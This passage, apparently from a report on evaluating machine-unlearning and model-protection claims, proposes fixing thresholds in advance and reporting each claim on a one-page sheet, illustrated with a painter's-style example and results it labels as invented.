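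Results for different claims can be compared only on the protocol and on whether each protection met its threshold. Comparing protocols means checking whether the testers fixed the claim and the threshold first, ran the controls, and let the attacker adapt. The games company can still choose a model by listing the claims it needs, rejecting every model that misses one, and deciding among the rest by price or picture quality. Yu and colleagues do something similar in a second ranking, which admits only methods that keep at least 80% of what the model should remember and increase breakdowns by at most 20 points, then orders them by suppression alone.

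Fixing the threshold in advance also addresses the problem of flattering metrics. But a developer can pick an easy threshold, so buyers have to look at the number as well as whether the method passed. Counting the thresholds met would also bring back the weighted score, giving equal weight to claims that differ greatly in importance.

### A one-page report

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) expects reports to state attackers' budgets, their access and the cost of the defence in a standard form. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) asks for the untreated model as a do-nothing baseline, and says that any combined score should come with its components, weights and sensitivity. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's errors for each system separately. One page per claim has room for all of this. Here the studio fills it in for the painter's style,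 with invented results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody can bring the style back with 20 of her pictures and one day on one GPU |
| Asset, and who benefits | Her style (data); the painter |
| Risk variable and failure event | How often the model produces the style; a classifier names her |
| Threshold, with the date it was fixed | After the attack, at most 5 points more pictures in her style than from the control; fixed before testing |
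| Attacker | Has the weights, knows the unlearning method, tries five learning rates, and the tester reports the best |
| Controls | The model before unlearning; a similar model that never learned her style, after the same attack |
| Primary result | 68% for the altered model and 65% for the control, 1,000 pictures each; difference 3 points (95% interval −1 to 7) |
| Detector's errors | Measured by hand on 300 pictures from each model |
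| Cost in utility | Other styles recognised 2 points less often (limit 3) |
| Cost of the protection | Six GPU hours for each removal |
| Other protections present | Lock and fingerprint; tested on the finished file |
| Not tested | More than 20 pictures; other starting models |
| Verdict | Not shown |

The measured difference is below the threshold, but the interval extends to seven points. The studio said that failing to detect the style's return was the more serious error, so it can't count an uncertain result as a pass. If the difference stayed at three points, about 4,300 pictures from each model would be enough to settle the question.

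A cover sheet can then list the verdicts without adding them up:

| Claim | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 paintings | Copying rate below 5% for every painting | No copies in 216 attempts at each; limit 3.8% | Met |
| The painter's style | At most 5 points above the control | 3 points, possibly 7 | Not shown |
| The lock | Holds against $2,000 of computing | Broken for $50 | Not met |
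| Ownership | Flags under 0.3% of independent models and finds 90% of altered copies | Flagged 0 of 1,000; found 97 of 100 | Met |
| Use of a painter's work | Detects it at a 1% false positive rate | No models trained without her pictures | Not tested |

The games company may care mostly about the first line, because a copied painting in one of its games could lead to a lawsuit. An investor who values the studio for its licence fees should worry about the third line. Nobody has tested the only claim made for the second painter's benefit.
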